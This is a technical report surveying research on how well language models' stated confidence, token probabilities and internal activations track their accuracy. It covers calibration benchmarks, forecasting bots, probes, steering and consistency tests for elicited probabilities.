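| Actual chance of success | Reasoning models state | Chat models state |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 54% |
| 92% | 83% | 76% |

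Most of the hard-easy effect in LifeEval therefore comes from the chat models.

Some reasoning models may have drawn on memorised life tables, which are public. Michael and colleagues used another model to look for specific table values in the written reasoning, and it found strong evidence of them in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 also had a low coefficient, at 0.18, and only one of its 751 answers showed such evidence.

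LifeEval is also an easier test of self-knowledge than most. The uncertainty comes from chance, since nobody could know when a particular man will die, and the prompt states the margin that makes the question easy or hard. A question about a fact the model never learned usually contains no such hint about its difficulty.

### Why a slow fall in confidence defeats the warning

Suppose a program accepts every answer with a stated confidence of at least 50% and sends the rest to a person for review. At the rates in the table above, it would accept both groups' answers to easy questions. On the hardest questions, which the check is meant to catch, it would send the reasoning models' answers for review but accept the chat models' answers, although 90% of those answers are wrong.

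Raising the confidence threshold helps if the analyst knows how a model's confidence relates to its accuracy. For the chat models, a cut-off of about 65% would separate the questions they are more likely than not to answer correctly from the rest. But the useful range is narrow, because their confidence changes by only 22 points even across a very large change in difficulty. Models also tend to give round numbers, so they use only about five values in that range.

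Noise then more often hides which of two questions is harder. If each stated percentage also varied with a standard deviation of 10 points for reasons unrelated to the question, the reasoning models would still give lower confidence to a question with a 30% chance of success than to one with a 70% chance in 99% of cases. The chat models would do so in only 78% of cases.

Michael and colleagues favour a simple explanation for the hard-easy effect that doesn't require a motive such as pride. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so a change in difficulty affects accuracy more than it affects confidence. A model that can't tell hard questions from easy ones does best to state its overall success rate every time, like the perfectly calibrated Model A earlier in the report. It will be overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones.

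That defence doesn't work for LifeEval, where the margin is in the prompt, but it may apply to ordinary factual questions. It also means good average calibration is little assurance that a model's stated confidence is accurate on an unfamiliar topic. A model that is right on 90% of common questions but can't recognise rare ones will state about 90% confidence on both.

### Scoring worse than a random guesser

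*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 200 four-option questions, which are kept private so that models can't train on them. A quarter of the questions are "unknowable" without access to a specific object or event, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Another quarter ask for an exact word from a well-known book. The rest test spatial reasoning and precise arithmetic. Each model answered every question three times and stated its confidence in each answer as a percentage.

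The researchers compare each model's Brier score with that of a guesser who picks an option at random and honestly states 25%. This guesser is right a quarter of the time, so the expected score is

$$0.25 \times 0.75^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25^2 = 0.1875$$

Five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than the random guesser (lower is better). This is less damning than it sounds, because the guesser's low accuracy makes its results easy to predict. A model that is right 58% of the time and always states 58% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.244, which is much worse than the random guesser's score.

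A fairer baseline is the score a model would get if it always stated its own overall accuracy $a$ as its confidence. That score is $a(1-a)$. The table compares actual scores with this baseline for the five models that scored worse than the guesser, four that scored better, and a human volunteer.

| Participant | Accuracy | Brier score | Score if always stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
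| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

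By this standard, the percentages from Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash contained some useful information, although both models scored worse than the guesser. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as it would have by repeating one number, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse.

The two leading models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, have the same Brier score, but more of Gemini's score comes from accuracy. Opus's stated percentages improved on its baseline by 43%, compared with 28% for Gemini and 50% for the volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. One volunteer is too few to compare the models with people in general.

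Models typically stated 25% on the unknowable questions. The prompt had suggested this value by explaining that 25 means "guessing randomly among the 4 options", although it also looks like a default that signals missing knowledge. Models were right on these questions far more than a quarter of the time, according to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, so some of the answers must have been guessable.

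Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wasn't overconfident on questions like the kiosk one, though it was severely overconfident on the spatial questions and the words from books. A plausible reason is that the kiosk question makes it obvious that the model can't know the answer, while a question about the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel looks like one it could answer from memory. Nearly all the model's percentages over the whole test were either close to 25 or between 80 and 100. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, was somewhat underconfident on all four kinds of question.

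More reasoning improved GPT-5's score up to a point, from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting (lower is better), but at high effort the score was 0.121. The researchers counted refusals as random guesses with 25% confidence, which would help a model that refused questions it would otherwise have answered confidently but wrongly. GPT-5 Nano refused most often, on 18.7% of questions.

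### Admitting ignorance in newer models

For models released later in 2026, some of the evidence concerns how often they decline to answer, and declining works like a confidence scale with only two values. *Omniscience*, a test from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, measures factual recall and how often a model answers wrongly when it could have refused or admitted ignorance. *Behold Mythos!* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June, ranked first for recall but 15th for avoiding wrong answers. It still had the best overall score, which balances the two.

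The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, describes a similar trade-off. Without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

For an earlier Claude model, the net score was the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, as hugobowne explains in *Honesty & Hallucinations*. Under that rule, an answer with probability $p$ of being right changes the score on average by

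$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

so a model gains by answering only if $p$ is above 50%. If Anthropic used the same rule for Mythos 5.1, slightly more than half of the additional answers were wrong. The score treats that as nearly neutral, but a user who would have seen "I don't know" now sees an answer that is about as likely to be wrong as right.

Claude Mythos 5.2, from November, showed a related weakness when it overrated minor variations on existing research. Its system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), therefore describes the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". This assessment comes from an exercise with biology and chemistry teams and doesn't involve confidence percentages.

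### Forecasters built from language models

The best case for trusting a model's percentages comes from forecasting. The website Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems and people give probabilities for future events, such as a company filing for a stock market listing by a certain date. In the summer 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals had led by 1.25 points in the spring and by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

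These results concern teams of systems built around language models. Metaculus, drawing on the developer's account, reports that the spring tournament's winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several research processes in parallel, including news searches and screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question. Language models then forecast from this material, and the program checks the forecasts and combines several runs. For the comparison with the professionals, Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten best bots, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

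Combining forecasts improves them because their separate errors partly cancel out. In the spring, the best single bot trailed the professionals by 4.5 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by around 2. Choosing which bots to include matters even more, since a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points in the summer.

Metaculus also enters simpler bots of its own, which come closer to a bare model. Each gets a news summary and a single prompt. The model must give the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes and a scenario for each answer before it gives a probability. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. One of these bots won the tournament in early 2025. In spring 2026, for the first time, none was in the top ten, and only one was in the top 20. A bot of this kind still placed 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, according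 to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, although only 54 of those people had forecast on most of the questions.

A percentage written by a single model is a good starting point, and the research and averaging that more elaborate systems add make up much of the remaining difference. By September, such systems had taken first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that developers combine models from different companies and rerun their systems on past questions to see which changes would have improved the forecasts. The reruns give developers feedback on calibration that a chatbot user asking for a percentage doesn't have.

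A good forecast may also be weak evidence of what the model itself knows. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. Some questions on the benchmark include the current prediction market price, which is already a probability. *The Copier Line* reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A model could do well on those questions by repeating the price, and its percentage would then reflect what the traders knew.

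## Do models hold more information about their ignorance than they state?

A model's probabilities for the next word could signal missing knowledge better than the percentage or range it states. Its activations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce and users never see, could too. Researchers can train a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict things from the activations, such as whether the answer is right.

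### Token probabilities and a tuned width

Gong and Castro Fernandez used these probabilities to get around GPT-4o's usual standard deviation of 0.1. For their Logit-based Calibrated Prior, they asked the model only for a correlation. They collected the most likely tokens (the short pieces of text a model writes one at a time) at each position in the answer and joined them into every number the tokens could form. They then multiplied the token probabilities to get a probability for each number. For one pair of columns, the result might be 50% for 0.7, 30% for 0.6 and 20% for 0.65.

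They then replaced each candidate $r_j$ with a bell curve:

$$f(r) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_j p_j\,\mathcal{N}(r;\, r_j, \sigma^2)$$

$p_j$ is the candidate's probability, and $Z$ makes the total probability between −1 and 1 equal 1. The width $\sigma$ is 0.4 for every pair, the value that made the true correlations most likely on 300 other pairs.

The table compares this prior with three others on the 2,096 pairs. The last column, calculated from the published averages, shows how much probability density each prior typically puts on the true correlation.

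| Prior | Typical width | Coverage of 95% ranges | Density at the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated mean and standard deviation | 0.10 | 49.1% | 0.02 |
| Token probabilities, width from a standard rule | 0.08 | 59.9% | 0.18 |
| Token probabilities, tuned width | 0.40 | 89.2% | 0.76 |
| All correlations equally likely | none | 92.3% | 0.50 |

Coverage alone would rank the last prior highest, even though it contains no knowledge. The density shows that the tuned prior is more informative, and that the first two are so overconfident that they do worse than a prior with no knowledge.

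Most of the improvement in coverage came from the tuned width. The token probabilities provided the best guess, which had the right sign equally often with either width, but little of the uncertainty. The standard rule sets its width from the spread of the candidates, and a typical width of 0.08 implies a spread of only about 0.1. Combining the spread and the width gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.08^2} \approx 0.13$. If errors are normally distributed, widening the stated 0.1 to 0.13 would by itself raise coverage from 49% to about 60%, which matches the observed increase.

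With the tuned width, the standard deviation before the cut-off at −1 and 1 is $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.4^2} \approx 0.41$, and 94% of the variance comes from tuning. Doubling the spread of the model's candidates from 0.1 to 0.2 would raise the standard deviation to 0.45, an increase of only 9%. The ranges are much better calibrated, but they hardly widen when the model's uncertainty rises. Gong and Castro Fernandez didn't test GPT-4o's stated guess with a fixed standard deviation of 0.4, so the token probabilities may have added very little.

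### Disagreement between paraphrases

Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Know but Don't Say*, take the width of a prior from the model itself. As described earlier, the mean and standard deviation come from the model's preference for a positive over a negative effect across paraphrases. After a sentence such as "The impact of age on stroke is", the score for paraphrase $i$ is

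$$s_i = \log\frac{P_i(\text{positive})}{P_i(\text{negative})}$$

This requires no known answers, and the width can differ between features.

Suppose the model assigns "positive" probabilities of 85%, 90% and 93% in three paraphrases. The scores are 1.7, 2.2 and 2.6, with a mean of about 2.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.4. The mean measures the model's confidence in the direction of the effect, but the method uses it as the size of the effect. A tiny effect would therefore get a large coefficient if every textbook mentioned it.

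The width of the prior has a worse problem, because it can be narrow even when the model knows nothing about a feature. If the model gives probabilities of 49%, 50% and 51% across the paraphrases, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is about 0.03, which amounts to near certainty that the feature has no effect. Disagreement between paraphrases measures sensitivity to wording, which doesn't always accompany missing knowledge. Agreement between repeated draws can mislead in the same way.

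The priors still improved predictions on 13 of 15 datasets when Rezaeimanesh and colleagues trained regressions on unrepresentative parts of the data, for example by leaving out certain age groups. On average, the priors recovered 42% of the lost performance. These gains are in the final predictions and could come mainly from the priors' means, so they are weak evidence about whether the widths follow the errors.

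### Do token probabilities rank answers better than percentages?

When a model picks one answer from several options, token probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than its stated confidence does. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested four models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The AUROC was 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities and 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. Cacioli found a similar gap for Gemma 3 4B on trivia questions, where the AUROC was 0.55 for stated confidence and 0.70 for a measure of how widely the model spread its probability across possible first tokens.

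But the raw probabilities can be far too high. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues had to divide GPT-4o's internal scores by 4.1 before converting them into probabilities. With two options, this lowers a probability of 99% to about 75%. They chose the divisor using 1,000 questions with known answers, so here too the level of confidence came from the data.

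Studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is better calibrated. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above token-probability confidence on the same questions, and even further above accuracy. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found that stated confidence was better calibrated on mathematics problems, with a calibration error of 15 to 36 points, compared with 68 to 75 for token probabilities.

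The type of question probably explains this. A model that writes out a solution has practically settled on an answer by the time it reaches the last line, so the probability of that line reflects how well it follows from the reasoning, even if that reasoning is wrong. Token probabilities are more useful when the model answers immediately.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 30 models and 10 tasks, describes stated confidence as a "lossy channel" for the models' internal probabilities. Prompts that encouraged a confident attitude raised stated confidence without aligning it more closely with those probabilities.

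### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar also trained probes on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. To measure how well a model could answer each question, they had it answer 50 times and calculated the share of right answers. They then trained a linear probe to predict that share from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Its weights define a direction in the space of possible activations.

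For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual share of right answers. A second probe predicted the percentage that the model would state. To compare the two directions, Miao and Ungar calculated their cosine:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{w_1 \cdot w_2}{\lVert w_1\rVert\,\lVert w_2\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so the two directions were nearly perpendicular. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but does not use it when stating its confidence.

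The geometry supports this only partly. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all pairs of directions are close to perpendicular, and two perpendicular probes can still give correlated outputs if the activations vary together along both directions. Miao and Ungar also compared groups of ten directions, which were about as far apart as random groups. But when they defined each direction as the difference between average activations, the cosine between the two directions rose to 0.26 in one layer.

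With this second measure, the cosine fell to −0.63 when a single prompt asked for both a solution and a confidence rating. The researchers call this "reasoning contamination", but their prompt asks for the rating first, and they recorded the activations before the model wrote anything. So written reasoning could not have caused the reversal, although the instruction to solve the problem might have.

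Other probes also outperform stated confidence. On Cacioli's trivia questions, a probe on the last layer of Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of 0.81, and a probe at the best of six positions reached 0.84. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.044 for a probe on a forecasting model and 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities.

Activations can also contain information about how much a model's numerical answers would vary. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026), Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar gave Llama-2-7B a series of numbers and sampled its prediction of the next one 100 times. Non-linear probes of its activations could predict the average and spread of these samples before the model had written a digit. The probes predicted the model's own distribution, though, which may be too narrow or centred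 on the wrong value.

### Steering stated confidence to match accuracy

Miao and Ungar used their accuracy probe to correct the stated percentage. Steering means adding a chosen list of values to a model's activations while it writes. Their method has five steps:

1. They ask the model to rate its confidence on the same questions with 11 different instructions, some cautious and some bold. For each question, they subtract the average activations behind ratings below 25% from those behind ratings above 75%. The average difference over all questions is the steering vector. Because each comparison stays within one question, differences in topic and difficulty largely cancel out.
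2. They add the vector at different strengths on validation questions and record the average stated confidence at each strength.
3. For a new question, the accuracy probe predicts the chance of a right answer. They adjust this prediction with a curve fitted to questions with known answers.
4. They look up the strength that produces this percentage on average.
5. They add the vector at that strength while the model rates its confidence. The model solves the problem in a separate run, without steering.

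For instance, Llama 3.1 8B stated an average confidence of 45% on mathematics problems without steering and 29% with steering at a strength of −0.5. If the probe predicted a 29% chance of success, steering at about −0.5 would make the model's stated confidence match the prediction.

| Model | Calibration error before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 points | 3.7 points |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 points | 3.3 points |
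| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0 points | 10.7 points |

These are large improvements, but the useful information comes from the probe and the known answers used to train it. Steering only makes the model write the probe's estimate, which a program with access to the activations could show users directly. Changing the steering vector's strength moved the stated percentages up or down, so the vector does affect stated confidence.

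### Which information does the model use?

A probe can show that information is present in the activations without showing that the model uses it. For example, a probe could learn that questions with obscure names usually get wrong answers, even if the names don't affect the model's stated confidence. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that probes could detect corrupted reasoning that stated confidence missed, but cautions that detecting such a state isn't enough to predict the model's behaviour.

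To find out what information a model uses, researchers have to change its activations. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues did this mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They wanted to know whether the model computes its confidence when asked or earlier, while producing the answer. Their prompt had a line break after the answer, then the request for a confidence rating. A language model processes text in order, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the request.

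Their experiments point to the earlier computation:

- Steering at the line break raised or lowered the confidence that the model later stated. Steering at the next token had no effect.
- When they replaced the answer's activations with averages, stated confidence fell to the lowest category. Restoring only the original activations at the line break brought part of it back.
- Replacing the activations at the line break with an average partly disrupted the ratings.
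- Copying these activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, and the reverse raised it.
- Preventing the final position from reading the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Preventing it from reading the line break changed up to 21%.

The researchers conclude that the model stores a confidence signal just after the answer and retrieves it later. Most ratings stayed the same in the last result, so this isn't the only route. With a longer prompt, blocking the line break had no effect, perhaps because the signal travelled through the tokens in between.

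In the same study, probes could predict both correctness and stated confidence from the token after the line break. Steering at that token did nothing, so the model doesn't appear to use the information there.

However, a stored confidence signal may reflect how ready a model is to stand by its answer and be only loosely related to whether it knows the answer. Kumaran asked models to rate their confidence and later let them either commit to their answer or replace it with "I don't know". The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. After he removed the part they shared with token probabilities, the ratings still predicted the decision but were close to chance at predicting correctness. In Gemma's activations just after the answer, the components for the decision and for correctness were nearly perpendicular.

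Internal confidence does seem to affect whether a model answers. In the abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B between low and high confidence, and its abstention rate was 66.5% at the low extreme and 7.0% at the high one. But they built the steering vector from the difference between questions where the model strongly preferred an answer over abstaining and questions where that preference was weaker. The vector may therefore include a general tendency to answer as well as confidence in the particular answer.

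### Circuits that inflate confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that produce excessive confidence. They studied two models with about 3 billion parameters, which first answered a question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they made a second prompt that replaced it with the correct answer. They selected the cases where this sharply lowered the model's confidence and traced the internal connections responsible.

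Less than 0.6% of the connections accounted for most of the effect. Removing them reduced the models' internal tendency to favor high ratings over low ones by 74% to 79%. Steering ten components lowered the calibration error of Qwen2.5-3B on one set of factual questions from 0.49 to 0.11.

Cacioli cites this study and the one on stored confidence as evidence that models have a useful internal signal but fail to report it. But in a control experiment by Zhao and colleagues, replacing the model's wrong answer with a different, plausible wrong answer lowered the preference for high ratings by 7.7, almost as much as inserting the correct answer did (8.5). Inserting an unrelated phrase lowered it by 8.7. The circuit seems to raise confidence in whatever answer the model gave, largely regardless of whether it is right.

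Such a change can also improve calibration without producing better warnings. When Zhao and colleagues increased the steering strength for Llama-3.2-3B from 0.5 to 0.6, calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.020, but the Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161, so the ratings had almost certainly become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On similar data, a standard rescaling of the stated ratings, fitted to known answers, achieved a calibration error of 0.008 without access to the model's internals.

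### Falling back on common words

If a model has little to go on, it may fall back on whatever is generally common. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found a simple mechanism for this in four families of open models. One direction in the space from which a model calculates its next-token probabilities encodes how often each token appears in general text. The model's prediction for a token $w$ is approximately

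$$p(w \mid \text{context}) \propto p_{\text{general}}(w)^{\lambda}\, L(w)$$

where $p_{\text{general}}$ is the token's general frequency and $L$ is the contribution of the context. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much the model relies on general frequencies. At 0 it ignores them, and at 1 they have their full weight.

The researchers started with the prompt "In the Louvre, we can find the" and replaced the Louvre with increasingly vague places, ending with "In this world". $\lambda$ rose as the prompt became vaguer. It fell over the course of a coherent Wikipedia article but stayed high when they shuffled the tokens. When they switched to a different article partway through, $\lambda$ jumped and then fell again, so it depends on useful information, not just the amount of text.

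Changing $\lambda$ also changed the models' answers. Reducing it by 35% removed 14% of the errors that Llama-3.2-3B made on school mathematics problems. In a broader test, each of the nine models improved at its best setting of $\lambda$, but the improvement was statistically significant for only two.

This resembles models' default of N(0, 1) for unnamed features but doesn't explain it. The most common tokens are punctuation marks and words such as "the". The context makes a number almost certain where a standard deviation belongs, so overall token frequencies can't explain why a model writes 1. Liu and colleagues speculate that models may have separate fallback directions for categories such as numerals, but don't test this. Alternatively, the statistical wording of the prompt may make 0 and 1 likely. In the formula, this would be part of the context's contribution, and $\lambda$ could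 be low.

An experimenter could test the first idea by looking in an open model's activations for a direction that encodes only how common each numeral is in general, then asking the model for priors with and without feature names. If the model relies more on this direction when the names are hidden, the default is probably a fallback for missing knowledge. If it relies on the direction equally in both cases but its answer changes to N(0, 1) when the names are hidden, a learned statistical convention is more likely.

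## How can one test whether an elicited number carries information?

Probes and steering require access to a model's activations, which users of most commercial models don't have. But anyone can change a question and check whether the answer changes as it should. Some of these tests work even when nobody knows the correct answer.

The estimate and its stated uncertainty need separate tests. GPT-4o's predicted correlations depended on what the columns were, but the standard deviation it stated was usually 0.1 regardless.

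### What an anonymised control can show

If a number stays the same when the experimenter removes the real names, it contains no information about the question's subject. If it changes, the model is responding to the names, but they don't necessarily make its answer more accurate. Plausible names for the synthetic pollen data made Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's estimates less accurate.

The anonymised answers are also a useful baseline for accuracy. With 20 New York home sales to learn from, Gemini's prior had a typical prediction error of 1.011 when it was given the feature names, 10% lower than N(0, 1). Nearly half of that gain came from narrower standard deviations around zero, which Gemini tended to give even without the names, so its anonymised prior also beat N(0, 1). Zou and Liu therefore treat the remaining 5.7% difference between Gemini's two priors as the decisive figure.

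The control can't separate understanding from memory, because removing the names blocks both.

### Shuffling the descriptions

An answer can change with the wording of a question without following its meaning. To test for this, Zou and Liu gave the eight columns of the New York data neutral names and moved every description to a different column. They then compared Gemini's new means with its original ones, first matching them by description and then by column. Their statistic is the difference between the two correlations:

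$$D = r_{\text{description}} - r_{\text{column}}$$

Suppose a model's original means were 0.5 for living area, −0.2 for age and 0.1 for lot size, in that column order. The experimenter then puts the description of age on the first column, lot size on the second and living area on the third. A model that follows the descriptions answers −0.2, 0.1 and 0.5. Its answers have a correlation of 1 with the original means when matched by description and −0.5 when matched by column, so $D$, the first correlation minus the second, is 1.5. A model that follows the columns repeats its original answers, and $D$ is −1.5.

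$D$ was positive in all 20 shuffles. If positive and negative values were equally likely, this would happen about once in a million. When Zou and Liu moved only some of the descriptions, Gemini's answers followed the columns less closely as the number moved increased. The wrong descriptions also made the prior worse. Its distance from the true coefficients rose from 0.45 to 1.09, and its predictions were 10% less accurate than those from N(0, 1).

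The once-in-a-million figure assumes that the shuffles are independent, which may not hold if a model ignores the descriptions and answers by position. Its answers would then have the same correlation with the original means every time, which could push $D$ in the same direction in all 20 shuffles. For Gemini, that direction would have been negative, because the pattern it produced when it could not answer zero has a correlation of 0.40 with its original means for these data. Answering by position therefore probably does not explain the result.

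In a follow-up on all 28 problems, Zou and Liu kept the real feature names and shuffled only the one-line descriptions. On 17 problems, the answers hardly changed, with a median correlation of at least 0.90 with the originals. For the New York sales, $D$ had been positive in every shuffle with neutral names, but was positive in none with the real names. The building energy-efficiency data exist in two versions. $D$ was positive in 80% of shuffles when the columns were called X1 to X8, but in only 30% when they had readable names.

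So a negative $D$ doesn't necessarily indicate missing knowledge. If a column is called "living area" but its description is about age, the two clues conflict, and Gemini's answers mostly followed the name. To test the descriptions, an experimenter has to make the names neutral first.

Zou and Liu applied this test only to the means. Applying it to the stated standard deviations would show whether a small value follows its feature when the list is reordered or stays at the same position.

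### Reversing the context

A model could pass the shuffling test by remembering that living area usually has a positive effect on price. Gong and Castro Fernandez tested for this recall with the fictional contexts described earlier, which reverse the usual relationship. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each context in two or three sentences, without mentioning the correlation. The researchers read every context to check that the logic was sound and that no phrase revealed the answer.

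GPT-4o predicted the reversed sign in 95.2% of the 84 cases. A model that relied only on recall would have scored 0%, and one that guessed would have scored about 50%.

In one of the failures, cars had unstable engines, and those with more horsepower were more likely to explode. GPT-4o correctly explained that drivers of powerful cars would accelerate slowly and take longer to reach 100 km/h. But it then predicted a strong negative correlation between horsepower and acceleration time, although its explanation implied a positive one. A sound explanation doesn't guarantee that the number given with it is right.

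The test lacks a control, because every context reversed the relationship. A model that treated any strange story as a cue to flip the sign would get a perfect score. Adding equally strange contexts that leave the relationship intact would rule this out. Even with that control, a pass would show only that the model can reason from information in the prompt, not that it knows something about the variables.

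Gong and Castro Fernandez also report that 92.9% of the 95% ranges contained the reversed correlation. But they had tuned the width of those ranges, 0.4, on other data, so the figure isn't evidence about GPT-4o's own uncertainty. A better test would use a context that removes the basis for a prediction. For instance, if the story said that the cars ran on a principle nobody had studied, a model's estimate should move towards zero and its stated standard deviation should rise.

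### Checking answers against each other

An experimenter can check some answers against each other without knowing the correct values. For example, the thrush genus *Turdus* belongs to the family Turdidae, which belongs to the order Passeriformes, so the genus can't contain more species than the family, and the family can't contain more than the order. The experimenter can ask for the three counts in separate chats and look for contradictions.

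The same rule applies to ranges. If a model's answers come from one consistent belief, its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles must each be at least as high for the family as for the genus. A range of 40 to 120 species for the genus and 60 to 100 for the family breaks the rule at the upper end, even if the best guesses are in the right order.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) applied this idea to probabilities of future events, such as a film reaching a score of 95% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. They tested whether the probabilities follow three rules. The probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1, an event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. Breaking one of these rules exposes a person to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. For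 example, someone who gives 60% to one outcome and 50% to the other, when exactly one of them must occur, would pay $1.10 for two bets that together return $1.

When Filbry and colleagues asked each question in a separate chat, the models broke the rules of probability in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked all the related questions in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one case out of 30. The researchers conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no belief that carries over from one chat to the next.

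Asking for related probabilities in separate chats is a stricter test of consistency, because in a single chat a model can read its earlier numbers and choose the next one to fit. But separate chats also produce small contradictions by chance, since a model's answers vary each time it is asked. Under the strict definition, giving 60% to a claim and 41% to its negation already allows a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the model a loss. Reporting the size of that loss would distinguish small contradictions from serious ones.

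If a model's numbers seriously contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. Coherence shows much less, because a model that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question and to its opposite is coherent, but its numbers carry no information about which answer is right.

### Why repeated agreement is weak evidence

Getting nearly the same answer when asking a model a question 20 times is a reason to trust that answer only if the errors in the answers are independent. Zou and Liu calculated how strongly the errors of different answers were correlated across all the coefficients in a dataset. The correlations were mostly between 0.92 and 0.99, whether the answers came from repeated draws, paraphrases of the prompt or models from different companies. For Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the correlation over 34 coefficients was 0.97.

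Part of this is automatic. Two models that both answer close to zero will make nearly the same errors, because each error is then close to the true value with its sign reversed. But the answers themselves also agreed. The correlation between Claude's means and Gemini's was 0.985 on the California benchmark with artificial prices, and 0.991 on the benchmark with random coefficients, even though there was nothing to know there.

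For a single coefficient, the effect of such shared errors is easy to calculate. Suppose answer $k$ is

$$m_k = \beta + b + \eta_k$$

where $\beta$ is the truth, $b$ is a bias that all the answers share and $\eta_k$ is random variation with standard deviation $s$. The average of $K$ answers then has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{K}$$

More answers shrink the second term but not the first. An analyst who treats the answers as independent reports a variance of $s^2/K$, which leaves out the bias. The table shows the consequences when $b$ and $s$ are both 0.3.

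| Answers pooled | Typical error | Reported standard deviation | Coverage of 90% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 74% |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 36% |
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.2% |

Zou and Liu saw the same collapse with real answers from Gemini. On the diabetes data, coverage fell from 0.76 with one answer to 0.10 with 20 pooled answers. On the California benchmark, it fell from 0.42 to zero. The average of 20 answers was no closer to the truth than a single one. This is what one would expect from the usual formula for the number of independent answers that $K$ correlated ones are worth:

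$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation $\rho$ of 0.95, 20 answers are worth 1.05.

Changing the wording doesn't solve the problem. Zou and Liu averaged 60 answers to 20 paraphrases of the prompt. For diabetes, the average was slightly closer to the truth than the answers to the original prompt, but for California and New York it was further away. Adding random noise within each rounding step left the correlations almost unchanged, so rounding isn't the cause.

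On the California data, most of the shared error came from the models' tendency to describe each feature's effect in isolation. Removing that component lowered the correlations between models from 0.96–0.99 to 0.09–0.78. On the benchmark with random coefficients, the correlations stayed above 0.95, so the models must share some other bias there.

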